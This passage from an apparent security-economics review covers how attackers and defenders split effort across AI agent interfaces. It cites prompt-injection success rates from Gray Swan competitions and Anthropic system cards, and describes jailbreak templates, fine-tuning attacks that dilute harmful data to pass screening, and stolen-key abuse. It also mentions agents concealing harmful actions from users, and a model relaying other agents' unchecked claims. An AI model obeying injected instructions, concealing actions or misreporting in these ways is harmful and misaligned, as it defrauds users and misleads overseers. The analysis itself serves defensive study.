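In their sample payoffs, the attacker gains 30 at an unguarded target and loses 10 at a guarded one. We can add a hypothetical second target, where he gains 10 if it is unguarded and loses 10 if it is guarded, and assume there is only one guard. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker goes to the second and gains 10. If the guard switches unpredictably, spending two-thirds of the time at the first target and one-third at the second, the attacker gains about 3.3 on average at either. The company would face the same problem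 if its only employee checking refunds had time to check only some of them. A filter that runs on every ticket doesn't have this problem, because checking one ticket doesn't leave another unchecked.

An attacker may find two targets equally attractive even when an attack on one would hurt the defender much more. Kiekintveld and colleagues assume that an indifferent attacker picks the target that suits the defender best, because the defender can often induce that choice with a tiny change in how it allocates its resources. A company that has made two interfaces equally attractive to attackers should therefore spend slightly more on protecting the one where an attack would hurt it more.

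### When the attacker's aims are unknown

To equalise the attacker's options, the defender needs to know what they are worth to the attacker. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), a report for a US centre that studies terrorism risk, drops the assumption that the defender knows this. In its basic model there are two assets, and the attacker can attack only one. The attacker values them at *a*₁ and *a*₂, which the defender can only guess, and the defender loses *d*₁ or *d*₂ if the attack succeeds. The defender's spending determines the chances *p*₁ and *p*₂ that an attack on each asset succeeds. The attacker sees these chances and attacks asset 1 if *a*₁*p*₁ is greater than *a*₂*p*₂.

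Because the defender is guessing, protecting asset 1 makes an attack on asset 2 more likely rather than certain, by an amount that depends on the defender's beliefs. In Bier's model, if both assets deserve some protection, the best division of the budget is the one where the last dollar spent on either asset reduces the expected loss by the same amount. The three-interface rule instead makes the options equally attractive to the attacker.

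She also shows that an asset can be "too secure". In an invented example, a refund fraud would cost the household-goods company $10,000, and the theft of its customer database would cost $100,000. The company thinks three kinds of attacker are equally likely: one who values the refunds four times as much as the database, one who values both equally, and one who values the database four times as much. An attack on the database succeeds 20% of the time.

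If an attack on refunds succeeds 40% of the time, the first two kinds of attacker attack refunds and the third attacks the database. The company's expected loss is about $9,300. If the company then hardens the refund tool, at no cost, so that attacks on it succeed only 10% of the time, the attacker who values both equally switches to the database. The expected loss rises to about $13,700.

In such a case, Bier argues, a defender who cannot improve the weaker asset might do better to throw the money away than to spend it on the stronger one. Normally the defender can spend it on the database instead. The danger is greatest when the money is earmarked, as when a refunds department pays for its own security.

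Bier's model also gives reasons to leave some assets undefended, particularly when the budget is small and the assets differ greatly in value. As the number of locations grows, the defender can cost-effectively reduce the chance of a successful attack only if the number of valuable targets stays bounded. A company that keeps connecting its agent to valuable systems will probably get less protection from the same budget each year.

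Like Böhme and Moore, Bier thinks that occasional small or moderate attacks can be a sign of good defence. That may be so, but a careless company could give the same excuse. The excuse would be more convincing if the company could explain why it had left the route open, and if it closed the route after the first attack when doing so was worth the cost.

### Unequal loot, partial defences and ignorant attackers

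Ten defences are useless in Böhme and Moore's example because the eleventh route pays the attacker as much as the first. With AI agents, the routes will often differ in value, because some interfaces give access to much more than others. If the eleventh route yielded only 5 while still costing the attacker 25, he would not use it. If the later routes yielded as little, he would not use them either, and ten defences would return 35.5, more than eleven do in the original example.

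Displacement to a less rewarding route is therefore a partial success. If the company forces a fraudster from $100 refunds to $40 vouchers, it saves money even if he commits fraud just as often. Displacement can also increase the harm. Bier warns that protecting some targets may lead terrorists to methods that are harder for them and bring less publicity but kill more people. A company that counts attacks without recording the harm from each will miss both effects.

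In Böhme and Moore's model, a defence also closes a route completely, whereas the filters that protect AI agents mostly make attacks harder. Bier's model fits these filters better because it assumes that no finite amount of spending gives perfect protection. Under that assumption, an attacker can still use a defended route and may return to it when the company hardens another.

An attacker can also respond by trying harder on the same route. Bier leaves out how hard the attacker tries, but a different paper, *Choosing what to protect*, includes it by making success depend on both sides' resources. A database thief who expects $50,000 might respond to a new filter by spending another thousand dollars to get past it.

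Defenders gain much more from a control that makes several routes harder at once. In Böhme and Moore's example, one control that added 11 to the attacker's cost on every route would raise the cheapest to 26 and end the attacks. At any price below 16.5, it would be a better buy than eleven separate defences. Human approval of refunds is such a control, as long as the approver doesn't simply click "yes".

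Reducing the loot has the same effect. If the company in that example could limit an attacker's takings to 14, he would lose money even on the cheapest route, and the company would need no defences. A cap on refunds could deter a small-time fraudster without anyone having to predict which interface he will try. It would not deter the database thief, who has no interest in refunds.

The remaining assumption is that attackers know what every route costs. Böhme and Moore give their attacker perfect knowledge, and Bier lets hers observe the defences. Real attackers may instead follow instructions they bought or copied. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, describe full rationality as a limiting assumption and model attackers who are only partly strategic. If half the fraudsters targeting the company know one trick for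 the chat box and never look for another, hardening the chat box stops that half even if the rest move to tickets.

An attacker's ignorance also affects whether the company should announce its defences. A fraudster who doesn't know about a new filter wastes effort on the hardened route instead of going straight to another. Yet Bier finds that the defender prefers a public allocation of defences to a secret one, because an attacker can avoid a strong defence only if he knows it is there. In her model, observing a defence doesn't help the attacker beat it. With language models it may, because someone who knows exactly what a filter looks for can word a request to avoid it. The company might do best to announce that it checks every refund without saying how.

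### Deterrence, displacement and other victims

An attacker gives up on a company when its best remaining route is worth less to him than whatever else he could do, which economists call his *outside option*. In the example with interfaces worth 8, 4 and 1, an attacker whose outside option is worth 9 never attacks. One whose outside option is worth 5 leaves after the defender spends one unit, which lowers the value of the best interface to 4. Deterring an attacker takes three units if his outside option is worth 3, and five units if it is worth 1.5. A company with a budget of four should therefore aim to deter the attacker whose outside option is worth 3 and accept that it cannot deter the one whose outside option is worth 1.5. This may be why Bier finds that the best allocation does not always move in one direction as the outside option changes.

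The attacker's outside option could be honest work, but it could also be attacking another company, in which case the attack has only moved. Suppose a fraudster will attack the easier target of two identical shops, causing a $10,000 loss. Each shop is equally likely to be the victim, so each expects to lose $5,000. If the first shop then spends $2,000 on security, the fraudster goes to the second. The first shop is $3,000 better off, the second is $5,000 worse off, and their combined cost rises from $10,000 to $12,000.

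The second shop will probably respond, and each can keep spending to stay slightly ahead of the other while the number of attacks stays the same. If one person owned both shops, and $3,000 at each were enough to make fraud unprofitable, the owner would spend $6,000 and end the attacks. Separate owners have no reason to count the harm they divert to each other's shops. This helps explain why *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), the published version of Bier's work, finds that it is better for the defender to allocate resources centrally.

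One company's security can also help other companies. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) studies games in which a group shares one level of protection. In the weakest-link game that level is the lowest effort anyone makes, in the total-effort game it is the average, and in the best-shot game it is the highest. If four companies protect themselves at 0.9 and a fifth at 0.2, the shared level is 0.2, 0.76 or 0.9, depending on the game. Companies that rely on the same gateway package also share a level of protection to some extent. If its maintainers make the package harder to poison, every company that uses it benefits, and none of them has diverted an attacker to another.

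Weak companies may harm strong ones in a slower way, by keeping attackers in business. In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) simulated 5,000 companies and 50 ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Each round, every group meets 100 companies at random. It attacks if it expects to profit and can afford the attempt, which costs more against a rich or well-protected company. Ransoms make the groups richer. Companies can invest in security, buy insurance or do neither.

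When companies did not have to invest in security, they lost everything in all 100 runs. When each had to spend at least 1% of its resources on security every round, they still lost everything, though most of the money now went on security instead of ransoms. The attackers survived on ransoms from small, weakly protected companies for so long that even the strong companies had run out of money after about 700 rounds. At 2%, the average chance of stopping an attack passed 70% by about the tenth round, compared with about the 600th under the 1% rule. The attackers had not yet grown rich enough to attack such well-protected companies, so attacks fell to zero.

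Hastings and Sethumadhavan also report that companies spent less on security in total under the 2% rule than under the 1% rule. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the simulation stops after 50 rounds without an attack. The companies have no income, so one that spends 2% of its wealth each round has about 36% left after 50 rounds and almost nothing after 700. Most of the apparent saving could therefore come from ending the simulation early.

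The study supports the idea that ransoms finance further attacks, but it cannot show whether hardening redirects attackers. Groups in the simulation meet companies at random, so a company that improves its security doesn't send attackers to its neighbour. A minimum security standard could help with both problems, by leaving displaced attackers fewer easy victims and by cutting off the income that lets them attack stronger companies. But the 2% threshold depends heavily on the simulation's closed economy. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let the companies' wealth grow by 1% or more per round, that growth outpaced the ransoms even though the companies' security had fallen to zero. The researchers declined to draw strong conclusions from that version.

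## How unevenly the interfaces of AI agents are guarded

To divide a budget among interfaces, a defender needs to know how easily attackers get through each one. Researchers have published success rates for indirect prompt injection through a few interfaces, namely tool replies, code repositories, graphical screens and web pages. The rates differ a lot, but the tests do too, so a gap between two rates can come from the interfaces themselves or from how they were tested.

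### A competition across three settings

Dziemian and colleagues describe the largest public test, a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people tried about 272,000 attacks against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task in one of three settings.

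| Setting | Where the attacker's text sits | Scenarios | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | In a field of a tool's reply, such as a message or a review | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use (the agent reads screenshots and works a mouse and keyboard) | In a sidebar, an advert or a similar part of the screen | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | In a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change | 15 | 2.51% |

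The household-goods company's support tickets belong in the first row, because a ticket tool returns them to the agent. In every setting, the attacker wanted the agent to do something close to its existing task. For example, the attacker wanted an agent sorting email to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read, and an agent fixing a bug to insert a backdoor.

The order in the table doesn't hold for every model. Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers beat that model, the most robust in the competition, in 1.1% of computer-use attempts and 0.6% of tool-use attempts. But the paper's figures show that computer use was also the weakest setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model, which failed in 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts.

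Computer use may also look safer in the table than it is. Three of the models cannot process images, so the organisers left them out of that setting, and at least two of the three were fairly vulnerable. Participants successfully attacked Kimi K2 in 4.8% of attempts, compared with an average of about 3.2% across the competition, and they broke DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced. These models raise the rates for tool use and coding but not for computer use. The reported 95% confidence interval for computer use, 2.96% to 3.31%, is so narrow because it treats each attempt as an independent trial. The attempts covered only eight scenarios, and a different eight could have produced a quite different rate.

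The attackers had advantages that real ones usually lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, they knew which tool call would count as a success, and they could watch the agent's response and try again. A fraudster attacking the household-goods company would first have to find out which refund tool the agent has and what details the tool needs. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. This claim is a little too strong, because the rates average over participants of very different skill, and an expert could beat the average.

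The scoring rules also made success harder. An attack that worked still counted as a failure if nobody submitted it for judging. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent also had to hide the harmful action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment test in about 53% of those, which gives its overall success rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 passed the test in only 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. The 2% figure is more relevant to attacks that don't need concealment, such as a fraudulent refund that goes through before anyone reads the agent's summary.

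The competition also gives mixed evidence on whether an attacker can carry a method from one interface to another. Of the 27 strategies identified among the attempts, only one ranked in the top three by success rate in more than one setting: attaching a harmful shell command to a harmless one. An attacker who changes setting may therefore have to learn a new method. Yet some participants found templates they could reuse by changing only a few words. The most successful template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who already has such a template needs little extra work to move from tickets to web pages.

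### Anthropic's tests of coding, computer use and the browser

Developers publish a system card, a long document of test results, when they release a model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives separate injection results for three interfaces. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken at least once. In all these tests the models reasoned in writing before acting and had none of the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

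| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

If the figures are taken at face value, an attack on Mythos 5 is 66 times as likely to work in the browser as in coding. At the hypothetical $2 an attempt, a fraudster would spend about $444 per success through code and less than $7 through the browser. Sonnet 5 does worst in computer use, so even models from the same developer can have different weakest interfaces. A company that switches models could change which of its interfaces is weakest without changing any of its own software.

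The columns are not strictly comparable, however, because Anthropic tested each interface in a different way.

| Interface | Attacker | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, which had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models | 200 |
| Computer use | Shade, which had practised directly on the test scenarios | 200 |
| Browser | Attacks by professional red-teamers | 10 |

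Shade is Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through search and trial and error, with some human help. For the coding tests, Shade had learned on older models before Anthropic used it against the new ones, so the coding column may make the new models look safer than they are. The browser column may overstate the risk, because Anthropic kept only environments in which the agent was sure to see the attack. On the open web, an agent may never visit the page that contains the attacker's text.

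Opus 5's weakest interface is the browser when attack success is measured per attempt, but coding when it is measured per scenario. Attackers broke 32.5% of coding scenarios, compared with 8.5% in the browser and 7.1% in computer use. But Shade had 200 tries at each coding scenario, while the red-teamers had ten at each browser scenario, so attackers had many more chances to succeed in each coding scenario.

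Counts worked back from the percentages show that successful attacks on Opus 5 were distributed differently across the three interfaces. In computer use, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, and in those scenarios only about three attempts in 200 worked. In the browser, about 48 successes fell in 11 scenarios, where more than four attempts in ten worked. The 11 browser scenarios are by far the best targets for an attacker who can make only a few attempts before being noticed, provided he can tell which they are.

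Safeguards outside the model turned the browser from Mythos 5's weakest interface into its strongest. Anthropic's *probes* inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Its *auto mode* adds a classifier, a separate program that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. With auto mode on, browser attacks failed in all 129 scenarios against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and succeeded in only one against Opus 4.8.

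In coding and computer use, Anthropic tested the probes alone. The probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% in coding and from 0.54% to 0.25% in computer use. For Mythos 5 in coding, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance. Anthropic gave the browser a stronger set of safeguards, so these results don't show that coding is harder to protect than browsing.

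How much safeguards help also depends on their quality. In an earlier post about its browser agent, Anthropic reported results for an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment. Against Opus 4.5, the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Anthropic argues that auto mode is strong because an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. If each missed 5% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in 400 would get past both. But both may miss the same attacks when the harmful action looks like normal work. A fraudulent ticket that reports a damaged kettle and a promised refund contains nothing that resembles an injected command, and the agent issues refunds routinely. An instruction to email the customer database to a stranger is much easier to catch. Auto mode's clean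 result in the browser is good evidence about the attacks Anthropic tried, but expecting the same result for refund fraud would be optimistic.

The company in the example may also not get these safeguards, because Anthropic describes auto mode as a feature of its own products that use the Chrome browser. If the company builds its agent directly on the model without adding protection, the figures measured without safeguards are more relevant.

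### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times as dangerous

Gray Swan ran another round of the competition in the first quarter of 2026. It had 28 new scenarios in which a successful attack does something irreversible, such as leaking data, destroying it or sending money. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models and turned them into a benchmark. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt, and the chance of at least one success in 15. The last column gives what the chance at 15 would be if the attempts were independent.

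| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, reported | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

In every row, attackers do worse over 15 attempts than the formula predicts. Rounding can't account for this. The 0.2% for Opus 5 could be as low as 0.15% before rounding, but even then the formula would give 2.2% at 15 attempts.

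As with Opus 4.5 in the first competition, uneven scenarios could explain the gap. If each attempt had a 5% chance in one of ten scenarios and no chance in the other nine, the average chance per attempt would be 0.5%. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 54% chance in the weak scenario and none in the others, for an average of 5.4%, which is almost exactly what Anthropic reports for Opus 4.8. The real scenarios are surely less extreme, and attacks that resemble one another could have a similar effect, but the example illustrates why persistence helps an attacker little against a strong target.

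This gives attackers a reason to move on, because a run of failures is evidence that the current scenario is one of the hard ones. After enough failures, the next attempt has a better chance elsewhere. The gap between the formula and the results was even larger for an older model, Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark broke the model in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% of the time within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38% and 99%.

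The same model can therefore have several correct attack success rates. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition, where most attempts were experiments by people still learning. The rate was 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had already beaten some model, 4.7% with Gray Swan's very strong attacks, and 8.0% in Anthropic's browser test.

Anthropic also compares Claude with other developers' models on the later benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust of those models, and 43.9% of the time against Luna, the weakest version of GPT 5.6. Anthropic is reporting on its competitors here, but the test may have put Claude at a disadvantage, because Claude ran without added safeguards while the others ran as the public gets them, possibly with safeguards. Training on similar attacks could have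 improved Claude's score, since Gray Swan gave Anthropic the successful attacks on its models after the earlier competition. The other participating developers received the same kind of data about their own models.

Newer models seem to be better guarded overall, but still unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says more simply that the model is more resistant to injection, which leaves out the possibility that some results did not change. But when the malicious requests came from the user, Opus 5.5 as an agent refused them at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared.

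Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model released in October, resisted adaptive attackers about as well as Anthropic's leading models in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in graphical computer use. A company might give its cheapest model the routine work of reading tickets and web pages, partly to save money, and that work exposes the model to text written by strangers.

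### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A low success rate is reassuring only if the attackers had a fair chance to study the defence. Attackers can choose their methods after the defence is in place, which is why the 2025 paper by Nasr and others is titled *The Attacker Moves Second*. A test with a fixed list of attacks reverses that order, because the attacks existed before the defence and the developer may even have trained the model to resist them.

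When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 with only those attacks would have measured a 0% success rate and might have called the model secure. But competition participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly broke it in more than a third of the scenarios.

Attacks transferred much better in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. The researchers suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits something basic about how models follow instructions. A fixed test made from such attacks would be hard for most models, while one made from attacks on weak models would be nearly useless for testing strong ones. Gray Swan has published 95 of the attacks on Qwen, chosen because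 they failed on all the closed models (those that outsiders can use but not download). The choice is sensible, since publishing the others would help criminals, but it means that any closed model from that competition would get a perfect score on the public set.

Benchmarks also become less informative once models score near the top. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases. Opus 4.8 nevertheless failed in 81 of 129 browser scenarios when professional red-teamers wrote the attacks. The newer benchmark is also a fixed list, of 1,130 chosen attacks, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 measures resistance to attacks that worked on other models earlier in the year, not what the same participants would have found if they had spent three weeks on Opus 5.

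VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, with "no safeguards needed". In the July tables, coding attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time when it reasoned first and 17.44% when it did not, with 38 of 40 scenarios broken. Opus 4.8 may have been much worse, but it is at least as likely that the test had become harder. Readers can't tell which from the published figures, because the July tables leave out Opus 4.6. Either way, a company that had stopped checking its coding agent in February because no attack had succeeded would have made a mistake.

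An interface can also become much harder to attack in a few months. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that by the 200th attempt the rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two rates correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. Anthropic's July test of computer use also had 14 scenarios, and Opus 5 failed in only one. If the two tests were similar, graphical computer use went from Anthropic's most obvious weakness to one of its better results in about five months. Testers who rely on last winter's ranking of interfaces may therefore be focusing on the wrong ones.

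The results of an adaptive test depend on how strong the attacker is, and the attackers in Anthropic's tests had limits too. Shade did not practise on the new models in the coding test, and Anthropic does not describe the browser red-teamers revising their attacks against auto mode. But Anthropic points out that a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt, whereas Shade knew the scenarios and could fail 199 times without consequence. These differences bias the results in opposite directions, and there is no good way to calculate a correction for them.

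### Interfaces without a published success rate

VentureBeat described prompt injection as a risk that for years "no one quantified", and welcomed the February card because Anthropic had broken its figures down by interface, number of attempts and safeguards. The competition also gives results by interface for models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the later GPT 5.6 models, Anthropic's figures from the newer benchmark combine coding, computer use and tool use in one number. A customer can see that Sol was more robust than Luna, but not whether either model is easier to attack through tickets or through web pages.

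Several of the household-goods company's interfaces have no counterpart in either set of tests.

| Interface | Closest test in the competition or Anthropic's cards |
|---|---|
| Support tickets | Tool use in the competition |
| Web pages | Anthropic's browser test, and computer use in both |
| Skill files | None; configuration files in coding scenarios come nearest |
| The agent's memory | None |
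| Descriptions that a tool server gives of its tools | None; the competition's attackers wrote only in tools' replies |
| Messages from other agents | None |
| Gateway package and staff accounts | None; an injection test cannot measure these |

Skill files should be tested separately because, unlike the other text an agent reads, they are supposed to contain commands. A ticket or a web page is only material to work on, so a well-trained model can learn to treat any command inside it as suspicious. A model that ignored the instructions in skill files would make them useless. If a warranty skill tells the agent to send a copy of each claim to an outside address, the model has to judge whether the company would want that, because it can't reject the line merely for being an instruction. High scores for resisting attacks in coding or in the browser are therefore weak evidence about skill files.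 Criminals have already circulated malicious ones.

The competition's design excludes delayed attacks through an agent's memory. Its scenarios end after a single turn by the agent, so an attack that plants a false note today and exploits it next week would count as a failure. The academic papers that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed hardly cover attacks through memory or through messages between agents.

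The Opus 5 card describes a possible weakness in systems of several agents but no test of an attack on them. Before publication, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal records. According to its review, the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that it could pass on those agents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it plans to analyse such settings.

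If the pattern is real, it could give an attacker a way around a well-guarded agent. Suppose the household-goods company has a cheap model read the tickets and a stronger one approve refunds. The fraudster would need to mislead only the cheap model, because the stronger one would receive its summary as a report from another agent rather than as text from an outsider. But Anthropic did not publish how often the behaviour occurs, and relaying an unchecked claim to a user is less serious than acting on a planted instruction. How often an attack would get past both models is unknown.

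## Other ways to the same model or the same capability

Some attackers want a language model to work for them, rather than to take over someone else's agent. The thief after the household-goods company's customer database, for example, may want a model to find a flaw in the gateway package and write code to exploit it. If he asks in the provider's chat box, the model will probably refuse, and if it doesn't, a separate filter may block the answer. He could instead try a feature the provider sells to software developers, a kind of input that the safety training covered thinly, somebody else's account, or a different model.

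### Developer features

In *fine-tuning*, a customer uploads example conversations and the provider trains the model a little further on them, so that it learns a house style or a specialised task.

*SafeTuneBed* (2025), which presents a toolkit for comparing defences, explains that refusals are fragile under fine-tuning. The developer's safety training is expensive, and the provider doesn't repeat it after a customer fine-tunes the model, because it assumes the model will still refuse harmful requests. An attacker using the chat box has to overcome the model's tendency to refuse in every conversation, whereas one who can fine-tune the model can weaken that tendency once and then ask for whatever he likes.

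Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, tested three features that OpenAI had recently added for developers building on GPT-4. To measure the effect of fine-tuning, they put 520 harmful requests to the model and had an unmodified GPT-4 grade each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 0.8% of the answers got a 5. OpenAI's filter rejected training files of harmful examples but accepted harmless files, and training on 100 harmless examples raised the rate to 71.2%. Training on two larger harmless files together raised it to 80.8%.

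Those rates depend partly on how the researchers worded their requests. When they left out a phrase designed to draw out an answer, the model with the 80.8% rate gave the most harmful kind of answer only 3.5% of the time. The choice of file also mattered, since one set of 1,000 harmless examples left GPT-4 almost unchanged.

The other two features were function calling, which lets a model operate external software, and retrieval, which lets it consult uploaded documents. GPT-4 readily revealed which functions it could call, and the researchers could get it to call them with arbitrary inputs. It also followed instructions planted in uploaded documents. These weaknesses matter most to someone who wants to misuse another developer's assistant. Fine-tuning is the feature that helps the database thief, because he wants the model's expertise and not its permissions.

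Providers have tightened their checks since then. In 2023, OpenAI's filter had already begun to block a harmful file that other researchers had used successfully on GPT-4. By 2025, according to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025), OpenAI rejected an entire fine-tuning job if its filters flagged a single example, and it audited models after training. The filters stopped that paper's early attempts. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a defence with four layers: screening the data, adding safety examples, testing the tuned model and filtering its answers in use. The survey also describes an experiment on GPT-4 in which disguised training data got past all four.

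Screening fine-tuning data is difficult because hostile examples may not look hostile. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran a collection of attack files through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one file, 1% of the examples were hostile, and every example the tool flagged came from the harmless 99%. OpenAI may well use a stronger filter on real fine-tuning jobs, but it would still have to check examples one at a time, and the harm may come from their combined effect.

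An attacker needs little money to fine-tune a closed model. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) paid an average of $50 per job, and each job took between 1.5 and 4 hours. They attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosted the Anthropic model, screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The researchers' best method scored close to the maximum on a test of 60 harmful requests. A language model marked the answers for willingness, detail and plausibility, so a high score doesn't prove that the instructions would have worked.

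Screening forced the researchers to dilute their harmful examples with harmless ones. On Google's models they could skip the dilution, which let them measure how much it weakened the attack. Compared with diluted data, undiluted data made Gemini 1.5 Flash more harmful by around 50 percentage points, but the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash by only 10 to 20, because diluted data already worked so well on it. The same screening would therefore have protected the newer model less.

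Fine-tuning also tends to preserve a model's abilities, whereas a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get round refusals, often makes the answers worse. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked did about as well on a standard knowledge test after the fine-tuning attack as before it. They conclude that releasing a fine-tunable model also means releasing "its evil twin". That is fair if the provider has no later check that catches the altered model, but the altered model is only as capable as the one offered for fine-tuning. The Anthropic model they tested was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, and by 2025 Anthropic was selling far more capable ones.

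The attacker also needs the skill to prepare a file that passes the screen. The provider then has the file and a payment record, and can examine both if it later discovers the abuse.

### Less-trained languages and kinds of input

A model learns languages and formats from an enormous range of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand requests that it hasn't learned to refuse, a problem Murphy and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. For example, a model might understand a dangerous request in coded text or in a language with little text online, but fail to recognise that it should refuse.

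Trying this costs almost nothing, since translation software is free and the attacker can use an ordinary chat account. A model that handles a language poorly is likely to give worse advice in it, and the attacker has to translate that advice back without introducing mistakes. He is as exposed as in any other chat, because the provider has the conversation on file and can translate it too.

Murphy and colleagues tried their jailbreak prompts, including some that used language and encoding tricks, on models that had not been fine-tuned, and found that the prompts had "generally limited potency". By 2025, known tricks of this kind were therefore a poor way to attack the models they tested, though new ones might have worked better. The prompts that worked best alone also tended to produce the most harmful models when the researchers used them in fine-tuning. If that relationship holds up, a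 developer who trains a model to resist a jailbreak prompt also makes it harder for attackers to use that prompt in fine-tuning. The evidence is thin, as the researchers acknowledge, because few of the prompts worked well alone.

These tests used text, and safety training may carry over differently to pictures and speech. Opus 5's resistance to injections in screenshots doesn't show how well it refuses harmful requests made through pictures or speech, because noticing a planted instruction is a different task.

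### Stolen accounts and keys

Software identifies itself to a model provider with a key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can send requests, and the provider bills the key's owner. The household-goods company keeps one in its gateway. A provider controls how strict its chat box is, but depends on thousands of customers to keep their keys secret, and some of them publish theirs by accident.

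Microsoft learned in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to produce illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers in a network it calls Storm-2139. By its account, some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access at various prices, and customers used them to make the content, much of it sexual images of celebrities. Only the members who wrote the tools needed much technical skill, since customers just had to pay and follow the instructions.

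Stealing a key doesn't remove the model's safeguards, so Storm-2139's tools had to get round those too. The theft mainly shifts the consequences to the legitimate customer, who gets the bill and is the first to be suspected. A key would be worth much more if it belonged to a security team in one of the restricted programmes through which developers share their strongest cyber models.

The risk of exposure was real. A court let Microsoft seize a website the network relied on, and after the court papers became public in January 2025, members argued about who the unnamed defendants were. Some apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email described a relay for stolen access with more than 3,500 users, though its sender may have had reasons to exaggerate. Microsoft calls the effect on the group a powerful deterrent. The lawsuit certainly frightened some members, but Microsoft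 published no count of stolen keys before and after it, so we can't tell how many customers found another seller.

### Another model with weaker safeguards

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced. Users can then run the model without the filters, logs and account bans that surround a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer cannot recall a model once copies have spread.

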